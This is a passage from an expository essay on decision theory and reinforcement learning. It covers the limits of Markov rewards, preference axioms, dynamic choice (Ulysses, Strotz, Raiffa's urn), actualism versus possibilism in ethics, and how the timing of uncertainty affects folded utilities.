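- a partial ordering of policies, which ranks some above others and may leave some pairs unranked
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of situations and actions of a fixed length, so that Alice can say how Bob should reach a goal as well as which goal to reach

For each form, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that captures them. In one example, an agent moves between two situations that offer the same two actions, and it should take a different action in each situation.

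To see why this is impossible, suppose the situations are lunch and dinner, the actions are eating fish and eating vegetables, and someone wants to eat fish exactly once a day. Let F₁ and V₁ be the rewards for fish and vegetables at lunch, and F₂ and V₂ the rewards at dinner. The four possible days then have these totals:

- fish, then vegetables: F₁ + V₂
- vegetables, then fish: V₁ + F₂
- fish twice: F₁ + F₂
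- vegetables twice: V₁ + V₂

The first two totals add up to F₁ + V₁ + F₂ + V₂, and so do the last two. The two acceptable days therefore cannot both be better than the two unacceptable ones. If they tie for best, all four days tie. Discounting dinner does not help, because it shrinks F₂ and V₂ by the same factor wherever they appear. Including the person's lunch in the description of the situation at dinner solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on whether the two meals differ.

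Whether a Markov reward can capture a weaker task, eating fish at least once a day, depends on what "capture" means. A reward of 1 for each fish meal gives 2 for fish twice, 1 for fish once and 0 for no fish. This ranks every acceptable day above the unacceptable one, but it does not make the acceptable days equally good. Any Markov reward that did would also make the day with no fish just as good.

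These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A policy's value is a sum of the rewards, weighted by how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action. Alice's requirements are therefore a list of linear equations and inequalities, and a computer can quickly find rewards that satisfy them or establish that none exist. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them.

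### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories instead of policies. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), there is a utility function u over histories whose expected value represents them. A step-by-step reward then always exists. The reward for a step t taken after a history h is the amount by which it raises utility:

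r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If the empty history has a utility of 0, these differences add up to the utility of the whole history. But r depends on the entire history so far, so the agent generally needs a complete memory to calculate it.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose A and B are two possible futures. Putting the same step t in front of both must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ for which

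u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The person who wants fish once a day violates the fifth axiom. They prefer a vegetable dinner to a fish dinner after a fish lunch, but not after a vegetable lunch. The factor γ, which multiplies the difference in utility between the two dinners, would therefore need opposite signs after the two lunches, but γ is never negative. Wanting variety is not irrational, so the axiom is better understood as a test of how outcomes are described than of whether the person is rational. The preference satisfies the axiom once the description of dinner includes what the person had for lunch.

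In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the sole acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a situation the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so they must be equally good under Bowling and colleagues' assumptions. This is like the woman's plan to stay in bed if she fails an exam she is certain to pass.

The other four axioms also rule out some aims. Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Someone who would refuse any chance of breaking a promise, whatever the gain, violates this axiom. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study what happens without it. Utility then becomes an ordered list of numbers, and later numbers matter only when the earlier ones tie. They identify a simple condition under which a reward needs two numbers, and show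 that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have when the reward is a single number. Someone who refuses any risk of breaking a promise could therefore still plan step by step, comparing options first by their effect on promises and then by everything else.

A fixed discount factor is more restrictive than γ(t), which can vary from step to step. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silviu Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The agent can jump down a level but never climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and Pitis also gives values to several mixed routes. In his example, rewards that fit the high path and the mixed routes imply that the low path is worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs with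 any fixed discount factor.

Yet the original values are consistent with the seven axioms that Pitis proposes for rational planning. Four are close to the usual expected utility axioms. The others require the agent to ignore differences between policies that never affect what happens, to rank later plans the same way before and after taking the first step, and to give the future less and less weight in the long run. Pitis derives from these axioms an equation like Bellman's, except that the discount depends on the situation and the action and can exceed 1 for some steps. A fixed discount factor can give the right value for the best policy, but it may give the wrong value for others. This matters to anyone who doubts that they will act optimally later.

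### How much of the past to keep

Few agents can keep their whole history, and most don't need to. An agent that wants to keep a total within a certain range only needs to know the total so far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running quantity of this kind to the state so that step-by-step methods can handle such aims.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the smallest summary that is enough. An agent can treat two histories as the same if they meet three conditions:

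- They end in the same physical situation.
- The agent is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both.
- They still meet these conditions after any further step that is the same for both.

If the agent's preferences are consistent over time and satisfy some technical conditions, this summary supports step-by-step evaluation, and any other summary that does so must draw at least the same distinctions. In the meals example, at dinner the person has to remember today's lunch but can forget yesterday's. The woman needs to remember which promises she has yet to keep, but not the conversations in which she made them.

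Another approach is to state the aim in a different form. A reward machine keeps a small record of which events have happened and lets the reward depend on it. Linear temporal logic uses formulas about sequences of events, such as "she never eats fish twice in one day". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that temporal logic and Markov rewards can each produce some orderings of policies that the other cannot. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare such forms to languages, which differ in what they can express and how easy they are to use. On their account, a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to represent. Markov rewards remain attractive despite their limits because they work with dynamic programming.

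### Values in the way people divide up possibilities

Haskell derives the division into situations from preferences that the agent already has. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that for people the division is itself part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She now rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she instead asked whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different lunch, even with the same tastes and the same food in the house.

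One could reply that the division merely reflects values held elsewhere, and Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. Suppose an engineer builds three robots for a hedge maze, one to trim the hedges, one to find the way out and one to clear the paths. The trimmer has to represent the height of the hedges, while the route-finder can use a floor plan. For each robot, the engineer can choose the division that best balances the quality of the plans against the computation required. The robot's reward, its abilities and the facts about the maze then explain the division.

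People's divisions also have other sources. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches how French uses verbs of motion. Masha's division comes from values she no longer claims to hold. Divisions like these influence people's actions but don't follow from their present explicit values, so Aronowitz concludes that the divisions are part of what people value.

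The evidence supports the first step of this argument better than the last. The experiment shows that people divide events in ways that their current aims don't explain, but a habit can affect what someone has for lunch without being a value. Aronowitz knows of no study testing whether past values survive in present divisions, as they do in Masha's case. The practical point holds even if Masha's question is only a habit. A calculation compares only the options and outcomes on the list, so whoever draws up the list influences the answer. Aronowitz restricts her claim to agents with limited computing power. For an ideal agent in Jeffrey's theory, an act is equally desirable however the agent groups the possibilities.

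### Whether a rich enough theory says anything

If a utility function can assign any value to any history, every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. When nothing is uncertain, one can simply give 1 to the history that the agent produces and 0 to every other. The proof is almost as short when chance is involved:

- Let π be any policy, and let u(h) be 1 if every action in the history h is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.
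- An agent following π is certain to get 1, and no policy can get more, so π maximises expected utility.

The woman could take the course and then the ordinary job even if she passes. This seemingly pointless policy was the worst of her three, but the new function gives it 1, the highest possible score.

Richer outcomes also make the axioms harder to violate, so the axioms provide no protection. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that when outcomes are histories, two different actions can never lead to the same outcome, since the action is part of the history. Independence applies to prospects that share a part, so it then places little restriction on choices between actions. Including regret in the outcomes removed the conflict in Allais's puzzle in the same way.

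Requiring the reward to be Markov does not solve the problem either. If a policy depends only on the present situation, then giving a reward of 1 for the action it prescribes and 0 for any other makes that policy optimal. The impossibility results of Abel and colleagues apply when Alice wants several policies to be equally good or ranked in a certain order, but watching someone follow one policy does not reveal how that person ranks the others.

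Broome responds by counting two outcomes as distinct only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can distinguish the two ways of staying at home, because it is reasonable to care about cowardice. But a person could not escape a cycle by saying that staying at home is better when the name of the rejected option begins with R. This restriction gives transitivity some content again, but someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another, whatever they are.

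*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends a moderate version of the Humean view against Broome. It argues that standard decision theory presupposes that the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent, so whether the description is legitimate is a separate question. Separating the two questions seems right, but unless something else limits the descriptions, a person can still remove any inconsistency in her choices by redescribing the problem. The theory constrains her more when she says what matters to her before she chooses.

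Another answer is to weigh how well a utility function fits someone's behaviour against how simple it is. Suppose a shopper makes a thousand choices between identical goods at different prices and takes the cheaper one 990 times. "She prefers to pay less" explains nearly all her choices and predicts the next one. A function that gives a utility of 1 only to what she actually did fits every choice, but it needs an entry for each one and predicts nothing until she has chosen. Finding a short description that fits a long record is a real discovery, because most possible records have none. But this approach may treat a genuine concern as a mistake. The ten exceptions might all have been purchases from a shop that pays its staff well. Simplicity also depends on the words available, and "pays its staff well" is a short description only for someone who already has the idea of fair pay.

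One can also accept the conclusion. On a view associated with the philosopher Francesco Guala, expected utility theory is a way to organise preferences and not a claim that behaviour could refute. Someone who has put her preferences into this form can still work out what they imply for a choice she has not yet considered. But on this view the theory gives no grounds for criticising a person who is always willing to redescribe the outcomes.

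### Why continuation value is less exposed

Adding continuation value gives a theorist much less freedom than choosing a utility function over histories. The woman's folded utilities of 20, 24 and 14 follow from what she said each year would be worth, which posts would be open to her and how likely she was to pass, and nobody chose them to match what she did. If she takes the course, passes and then takes the ordinary job, by this calculation she has made a mistake that lowers her utility by 10.

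No choice of values for the two posts can make her policy the best one. If the ordinary job next year is worth x, however she comes to it, her policy yields 4 + x, while taking the job this year yields 10 + x. The policy is 6 worse whatever x is, and whatever the skilled post is worth.

To defend her, the theorist would have to say that the ordinary job is worth more to her after the course than without it, by at least 6 on average, and that after a pass it is worth at least as much as the skilled post. This may be true, since she might be proud of having studied and dislike the pressure of skilled work. But it is a specific claim about what she cares about, and the theorist can check it, for example by asking her or seeing what she would give up to take a course that leads to no new post.

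This protection depends on the theorist settling the immediate utilities and the probabilities independently of the choice they are supposed to explain. If the theorist adjusts them after seeing what the agent does, the continuation value calculated from them will fit her behaviour as easily as the function that assigned her policy a value of 1.

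## Deciding which later choices to assume

So far the woman has counted on taking the skilled post if she passes. Suppose she now doubts this, and thinks that with probability q she will drop the post for something worth only 5 to her. A pass is then worth 20(1 − q) + 5q = 20 − 15q, and the course is worth

4 + 0.8 × (20 − 15q) + 0.2 × 10 = 22 − 12q

The job is still worth 20, so the course is better only if q is below 1/6. If she has a 50% chance of dropping the post, the course is worth 16, so she should take the job.

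This calculation treats her later choice like the exam result, as something to predict. Bellman's V(s) is the value of the best action in situation s. To use a prediction instead, she averages over the actions she might take there:

W(s) = Σ p(a|s) Q(s,a)

The sum runs over the actions a, and p(a|s) is the probability that she will take a in s. She calculates Q with W in place of V. If she is certain to choose the best action, W equals V.

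Dropping the post would be her own choice, but she can't value the course at 22 just because she could plan to keep the post. A plan helps only if it changes what she does. If making a firm plan lowered q from 1/2 to 1/10, the value of the course would rise from 16 to 20.8 and she should take it. If she would ignore the plan when the time came, the course would still be worth 16.

Suppose she can also sign a contract now that will hold her to the skilled post if she passes. The course is then worth 22 minus the cost of the contract. When q is 1/2, she should pay up to 2, because at a higher price the job is better. When q is 1/10, she should pay only up to 1.2, because the course is worth 20.8 without the contract.

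### Walking along a cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) has an example in which two learning methods differ only in what they assume about later choices. A program has to get from the bottom left corner of a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns to the bottom right corner. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and puts the program back at the start. There is no discounting.

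At each step the program takes the action it currently rates highest with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. The random moves let it find out about actions it would otherwise neglect. After every move, both methods adjust the estimate of Q for the action just taken. They move it towards the reward plus an estimate of what follows, and they differ in the second part:

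- Q-learning uses the highest Q of any action in the new square.
- Sarsa uses the Q of the action that the program actually takes next, even if that action is a random one.

Q-learning values each action as if every later choice will be the best one, so it learns the shortest route, 13 steps along the edge of the cliff. Sarsa's estimates include the effects of the program's own random moves, so it learns to climb away from the edge before crossing, which takes up to 17 steps.

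During training, Sarsa earns a higher total reward per attempt, roughly −25 against roughly −50 for Q-learning. A program that walks along the edge has a 0.025 chance of a random step down on each of the ten squares. Leaving aside its other random moves, it gets past all ten with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.78, so more than a fifth of its crossings end in a fall.

Yet the edge is the best route for a program that never moves at random. Sutton and Barto note that if the exploration rate gradually falls to zero, both methods settle on it. Q-learning's values are right once the program has stopped exploring, while Sarsa's are right for as long as it still explores. Someone in the woman's position has to decide whether she is more like the program that has stopped exploring or the one that hasn't, and her lapses, unlike the program's, will be her own choices.

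### Ulysses and the Sirens

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past an island where the Sirens sing so sweetly that their listeners never want to leave. He would most like to hear them freely and then go home to Ithaca, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. Suppose the possible outcomes have these utilities for him before he reaches the island:

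| Choice now | Later choice | Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the mast | none | home, with some humiliation | 8 |
| Sail unbound | sail on | home, with no humiliation | 10 |
| Sail unbound | stay | life on the island | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this story to compare three ways of choosing. A naive chooser treats every path through the tree as open and sets off on the best one. Naive Ulysses sails unbound, expecting 10, and gets 0. A sophisticated chooser first predicts his later choices and counts only the paths he will actually follow. Sophisticated Ulysses compares 8 for being tied up with 0 for sailing unbound, so he has himself tied up. If he thought he would stay with probability p, sailing unbound would be worth 10(1 − p), and he should risk it if p were below 0.2. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even when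 he would later rather do something else. Resolute Ulysses sails unbound, hears the song and goes home.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz found the same conflict in ordinary saving and spending. He considered a consumer who abandons her plan even though her means and later desires turn out exactly as she expected. The cause can be the way she discounts. Suppose she divides the value of anything t years away by 1 + t, and can have either 10 in two years or 16 in three. Today these are worth 10/3 = 3.3 and 16/4 = 4, so she plans to wait for the 16. Two years later they are worth 10 and 16/2 = 8, so she takes the 10. With a fixed discount factor γ, she would compare 10γ² with 16γ³ today and 10 with 16γ in two years, and the two comparisons would always give the same answer. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Strotz noted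 that any discount function that isn't exponential leads to inconsistent preferences.

Strotz's remedy was to reject every plan that one expects to abandon and choose the best of the rest. It can also be worth paying to ensure that one keeps to a better plan. The economist Alfred Marshall had already noticed that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts, although buying in bulk would have been cheaper, because they didn't trust themselves with a stock at home.

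Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes Hammond's 1976 version of the problem, which involves a drug. Someone would most like to take the drug while it is harmless and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. Once he has started, he will prefer to carry on. If he is naive he becomes an addict, and if he is sophisticated he never starts. His own action changes his preferences, whereas those of Strotz's consumer change merely because time passes. Hammond argued that the cause matters less than the reversal itself, because in either case someone who foresaw the reversal might have chosen differently at the start.

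Each way of choosing has something in its favour. All three agree when the agent maximises expected utility, keeps the same aims and either doesn't discount or uses a fixed discount factor. The naive method then saves the agent from having to predict her own choices. It also avoids mistakes caused by undue pessimism. If the woman wrongly puts q at 1/2, she takes the job and never finds out that she would have kept the skilled post. But there seems to be no good reason to ignore a prediction as reliable as Ulysses's.

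An agent who uses sophisticated choice never starts a plan that she knows she won't finish, but she may end up with less than she could have had. Ulysses gets 8, although only his own later choice kept him from getting 10. Some philosophers conclude that he is rational when he chooses the mast but not over the voyage as a whole.

McClennen's case for resolute choice starts from this loss. The resolute agent gets the 10 and doesn't have to pay for rope. Lotito applies the idea to the drug as well, so that the resolute user stops in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes a narrower view, on which resolute choice and sophisticated choice recommend the same thing to someone like Ulysses, whose attitudes the song will change. The narrower view seems right for these two cases. If an addict would stop because he once resolved to, the drug isn't very addictive, and a sophisticated chooser would have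 predicted that he would stop and taken the drug too.

### Changing course without changing one's mind

Someone who violates the independence axiom can face the same conflict even if her tastes never change. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa showed this in 1968 with an example that Lotito retells. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at 9.00 the agent draws one. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball gives her a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8.55 she has to announce what she will choose if she draws a white ball, and at 9.05 she chooses.

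This has the same form as the trees for Allais's puzzle. Someone with the popular preferences says in advance that she will take the certain million if the orange prize is also $1 million, and the gamble if the orange prize is nothing. If a white ball is drawn, she faces the same choice in both cases, so her preference at that point conflicts with one of the two announcements.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which is the risk-weighted expected utility that Thoma and Weisberg examine, allows such preferences. It values a gamble at the utility of its worst outcome, plus each step up to a better outcome multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the weight is the square of that probability, and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. If the orange prize is $1 million and she plans to gamble, she has a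 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, so the plan is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.990. The other values follow in the same way:

| When she evaluates it | Certain million after white | Gamble after white |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, orange wins $1 million | 1 | 0.990 |
| Before the draw, orange wins nothing | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| After drawing a white ball | 1 | 1.653 |

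Suppose the orange prize is $1 million. Before the draw she wants to take the certain million, but after a white ball she wants to gamble. If she is naive, she says she will take the million and then gambles. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would gamble and would pay a little to commit herself to the million in advance. If she is resolute, she takes the million as planned.

Folding also gives the urn a higher value than any plan open to her. The choice after a white ball is worth 1.653 at that point. If she replaces the choice with this number, the urn gives her a 0.89 chance of 1 and a 0.11 chance of 1.653, which is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.653 = 1.008, while no plan is worth more than 1. An agent like this can't carry a separate value for the later choice back through the tree, because the choice's contribution depends on what she would have won with an orange ball.

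This explains why most defenders of resolute choice reject independence. An agent who meets the conditions under which all three ways of choosing agree still wants to carry out the best plan when she reaches its later parts, so she does not need resolve. An agent with Allais's preferences needs some answer to Hammond's charge that she defeats her own plans. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) answers that a risk she has already run can still be relevant after it is over. At 9.05 she should still compare the whole gambles she faced at 8.55, so she compares 1 with 0.990 and takes the million. Lotito considers this substantially the same as McClennen's resolute choice, which Buchak also discusses.

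The standard objection is that it makes little sense to choose against one's own preference. If at 9.05 she prefers the gamble, all things considered, then taking the million is a mistake by her own standards. If instead she values keeping to a plan, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, that value belongs in the description of the outcomes. She then ranks "a million dollars, as planned" above "a million dollars". If keeping her plan is worth more than 0.653 to her, she prefers the million even after a white ball, and she can take it without any special rule about resolve. If making the plan changes her tastes or leaves her unable to gamble, then making it is a further option at 8.55, like the mast, and the tree should include it and its costs.

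Whether the redescription is justified depends on what the agent cares about. In an example of Machina's, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. If the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother wants Abigail to have the treat and has no wish to toss again. Getting the treat in a fair draw can naturally be treated as a different outcome from getting it as a favour, and once the outcomes are described this way, the mother can work backwards as usual.

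The urn case is harder to treat this way. The agent planned to take the million because she gave little weight to a one in ten chance of something better. After a white ball, that chance is ten in eleven, so she no longer has that reason for the plan. She might still care about having taken a good gamble overall, as Machina supposes. But if she cares only about the money she may still receive, the orange balls can no longer affect it, and resolve would require her to give up a gamble she now prefers.

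### Alice and the wedding

Moral philosophers have the same dispute about obligation. In the main example that Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, use, Alice receives an invitation to the wedding of a former partner. The two once promised to attend each other's weddings. Her choices have these values, counting everyone's happiness:

- accept, attend and stay sober: +20
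- decline, go home and do research: +15
- accept, attend and drink: −20

Alice could stay sober at the wedding. As a matter of fact, however, she would drink and ruin it for everyone.

Possibilists hold that she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing she can do over time. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would lead to +15 and accepting would lead to −20. If she would drink with probability q after accepting, accepting would be worth 20 − 40q on average, which is more than 15 when q is below 1/8. Philosophers in this debate usually assume there is a definite fact about what she would do. They also agree that she is able to stay sober. They disagree about whether something she can do but won't do should count among her options when she decides how to reply.

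Possibilism fits the idea that people ought to do the best they can. It also keeps a simple principle of logic, that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. But Alice may do the most harm by acting on her obligation. Cohen and Timmerman imagine that if she drank, she would drive home and kill three pedestrians. Possibilists would still say that she ought to accept the invitation. They can add that she has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she would drink if she went. This gives her sensible advice, but it relies on the prediction that they excluded from her unconditional obligation.

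The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), also by Timmerman and Cohen, describes a related objection about advice. A friend who knows what Alice is like should presumably tell her to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman replied that the best advice can be false. If lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what we say, we should say "left", even though the child ought to turn right. But Alice, unlike the child, would listen to her friend's reasons and might agree with them.

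The philosopher Christopher Woodard tested possibilism on a choice without moral stakes, which is closer to the woman's choice. Smith would benefit from a trip, but if he buys a plane ticket, he will be too nervous to board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that Smith's nervousness makes no difference to whether he should buy the ticket. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman answers that boarding is within Smith's control whether the stakes are moral or prudential, so possibilists can treat both kinds of case alike. This answer is consistent, but it still implies that Smith should buy a ticket he won't use.

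Actualism has the opposite weakness. It excuses people from good acts because they are disposed to behave badly. Alice is excused from keeping her promise merely because she would drink, though she could easily stay sober. In a more extreme case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

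Possibilists can also excuse people from improving a bad character. Andy can give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer's work on helping others, but he will give only if he reads. Either evening can be part of a best possible course of action, so possibilists allow him to play games and do nothing about his selfishness, while actualists tell him to read.

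### What a present decision can secure

Even an actualist should disregard some predictions about what an agent will do. Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, gave an example in 1978 about a driver, Jones, behind a slow truck in a tunnel. Jones is going to change lanes illegally without accelerating. If we take it as given that she will change lanes, we would tell her to accelerate, and if we take it as given that she won't accelerate, we would tell her to stay in her lane. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would hit the truck. She should stay in her lane and not accelerate, since both are up to her now.

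Securitists therefore hold fixed only what the agent cannot settle by deciding now. A course of action is securable for her if something she can do or intend now would lead her to complete it. Suppose a professor is about to agree to review a student's paper but secretly intends not to write the review. If she could instead intend to write it, and would then do so, securitists say she ought to agree. If nothing she could intend now would lead her to write it, they say she ought to decline so that the student can ask someone else. The philosopher Douglas Portmore adds that the intentions and attitudes involved must be reasonable. On his view, someone cannot secure a healthy dinner if only an irrational belief that his life depends on it would keep him from ordering pizza.

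For the woman, the question about q then becomes whether deciding now can keep her in the skilled post. If a resolution made today would keep her there, she can count a pass as worth 20. If she would drop the post whatever she resolved today, a pass is worth 5 and the course only 10. This also seems the best way to keep what is right in resolute choice, since it counts a plan if and only if making it would lead the person to follow it.

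Alice cannot now secure staying sober, so securitists agree with actualists that she should decline, and the complaint about excusing bad dispositions applies to securitists too. Cohen and Timmerman also raise what Jacob Ross named the nonratifiability problem. In a modified example, Alice would go home after declining and play video games, for a total value of +5. Once at home she could easily do the research instead, for +15, but nothing she decides today would bring that about. The best course she can secure today is to decline and play games, because +5 is better than −20. Many securitists hold that someone who ought to follow a whole course ought to do each part of it, so as of today Alice ought to play games that evening. But when the evening comes she can secure doing the research, so her obligation switches to that, even if she has done everything right in between.

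Cohen and Timmerman argue that this reversal can put securitism in conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Suppose Alice is fully rational and foresees the reversal. She cannot now sincerely decide to play games in the evening, they argue, because she knows that she will then have decisive reason to work. If securitists tell her to make that decision, they tell her to do something she cannot do. Ross tried to avoid the problem with a revised securitism, on which the agent must meet the demands of each moment as it arrives, but Cohen and Timmerman argue that the same reversal occurs on his view.

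Securitists could reply that Alice ought to decline with the intention of doing research, although she won't do it, but then an intention would be right partly because of a result it doesn't aim at. They could deny that she has any obligation today, but she does have to answer the invitation. A better reply is that she ought only to decline and go home, and that what she does in the evening should be settled then. Cohen and Timmerman object that the value of declining still depends on the prediction that she will play games. If the games were worth −100 instead of +5, securitists would tell her to go to the wedding.

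This objection seems weaker than the others. A prediction can affect what Alice should do now without implying that she should later do what was predicted. If her brother were going to waste the evening, she would take that into account without concluding that he ought to waste it. Securitists often say that we should treat the parts of our own future that we can't secure as we treat other people's choices. The sophisticated chooser does this by putting a predicted choice into the decision tree and choosing afresh on reaching it. But securitists must then give up deriving today's obligations from an obligation to follow a complete course of life, which is how Portmore avoids contradictory verdicts about a course and its parts.

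Cohen and Timmerman favour hybridism, which uses two kinds of "ought". On the version they set out, Alice has a moral obligation to accept and stay sober, as possibilists say. But she has most practical reason to decline, because that leads to the best result among the options now under her control. Her bad dispositions neither change her obligation nor excuse her, and following the practical "ought" keeps her from going to the wedding and causing a disaster. The murderer who kills one person to avoid killing ten follows the practical "ought" but still does wrong.

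Hybridists tell Alice to decline and also tell her that declining is wrong, which may feel like two answers to someone who asks what to do. The obligation seems to play no part in her decision about whether to decline and to serve mainly for judging her afterwards, though it may also help her decide how much effort to put into becoming more reliable. The gap between +20 and +15 measures how much she loses because of her drinking even when she plans around it. The gap between 22 and 20 likewise measures how much the woman loses by taking the job because she can't rely on herself, and she could use that figure in the same way.

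## Checking when uncertainty is resolved

The woman has always heard her exam result before choosing a post. Folding can fail if the choice has to come before the result, even for someone who chooses perfectly.

Suppose a diplomat's employer will send him to country A or country B, and he has time to learn only one language before he leaves. The posting is worth 1 to him if he has learned the right language and 0 if he hasn't. If he knows which country he is going to, he learns its language and gets 1. But if the two postings are equally likely and he must pick a language before he finds out where he is going, he has only a 50% chance of picking the right one, so his expected utility is 0.5.

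No expected utility function over postings can give these three numbers, because it would have to give A and B a utility of 1 each, and any average of 1 and 1 is 1. The error is substantial. Suppose he could also go to country C, where he already speaks the language but which he likes less, so that it is worth 0.6.

| Prospect | Hears before choosing a language | Hears after choosing a language |
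|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Even chance of A or B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C for certain | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the news comes late, he prefers A to C and B to C, but he prefers C to a coin toss between A and B. Anyone who didn't know about the languages would think he was confused. If the news comes early, he prefers the coin toss to C.

### Why independence fails

Let F be a probability distribution over outcomes x, let a be an action the agent must choose before learning x, and let u(x,a) be the utility of the two together. The value of facing F is

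V(F) = max over a of ∫u(x,a)dF(x)

The integral is the average utility of a under F. If the diplomat goes to A with probability p, learning A's language is worth p and learning B's is worth 1 − p, so V is the larger of the two. V falls in a straight line from 1 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.5, then rises in a straight line back to 1 at p = 1.

V is always convex in the probabilities, which means that mixing two distributions never gives more than the average of their separate values. To prove this, take distributions F and G and mix them in proportions α and 1 − α. For any fixed action, the average utility under the mixture is the same mixture of the two averages. Therefore:

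V(αF + (1 − α)G) = max over a of [α∫u(x,a)dF(x) + (1 − α)∫u(x,a)dG(x)] ≤ αV(F) + (1 − α)V(G)

The inequality holds because a single action has to serve for both F and G on the left, whereas V(F) and V(G) can each use their own best action. The right-hand side is also what the agent would get by learning whether F or G applied before acting, so the convexity of V is equivalent to the advantage of learning early. The two sides are equal if the same action is best under both distributions, as it would be if A and B shared a language.

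The diplomat is indifferent between A and B, so under independence he should remain indifferent when each is mixed equally with B. B mixed with B is still B, worth 1, but A mixed with B is the even chance, worth 0.5. The violation can also reverse a strict preference. If a match in A were worth 1.1, he would prefer A to B, but A mixed with B would be worth only 0.55, while B mixed with B would still be worth 1.

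Unlike the people in Allais's puzzle, who violate independence because of how they feel about risk, the diplomat has no unusual attitude to risk. He maximises expected utility at every step, and the violation of independence appears only when someone describes his prospects without mentioning the language.

### Where the missing choice can go

One repair is to define utility on pairs of posting and language. "A with A's language" has utility 1 and "A with B's language" has utility 0, and likewise for B. Learning A's language when the two postings are equally likely then has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, as it should, and independence holds for lotteries over the pairs.

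Another approach is to keep the order of events in the decision tree. Backward induction gives 0.5 for the tree in which the diplomat chooses a language before hearing the news, and 1 for the tree in which he hears the news first.

Bellman's equations also still work if the description of his situation includes his probabilities. The state "no language yet, and a probability p of going to A" has a definite continuation value, the larger of p and 1 − p. A problem arises only if someone tries to divide this value between the two postings, because the best language depends on the probabilities of both.

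A utility that depends only on the outcome can account for a later choice only if the agent learns the outcome before choosing. Each outcome's utility can then include the value of the best choice that follows it. If the agent must choose before learning the outcome, utility can still account for the choice, but only if the outcomes are defined to include the action or the timing as well.

The woman's figures depend on the same condition. Suppose she must accept or turn down the ordinary job before her result arrives. If she turns it down and then fails, she has no work, which is worth 0. Turning it down for a chance at the skilled post is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, more than the ordinary job's 10. The course is now worth 4 + 16 = 20, the same as taking the job this year. The earlier folded utilities of 24 for a pass and 14 for a fail are still right when she is certain of the result, but their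 average of 22 is 2 too high.

### Spending before the income is known

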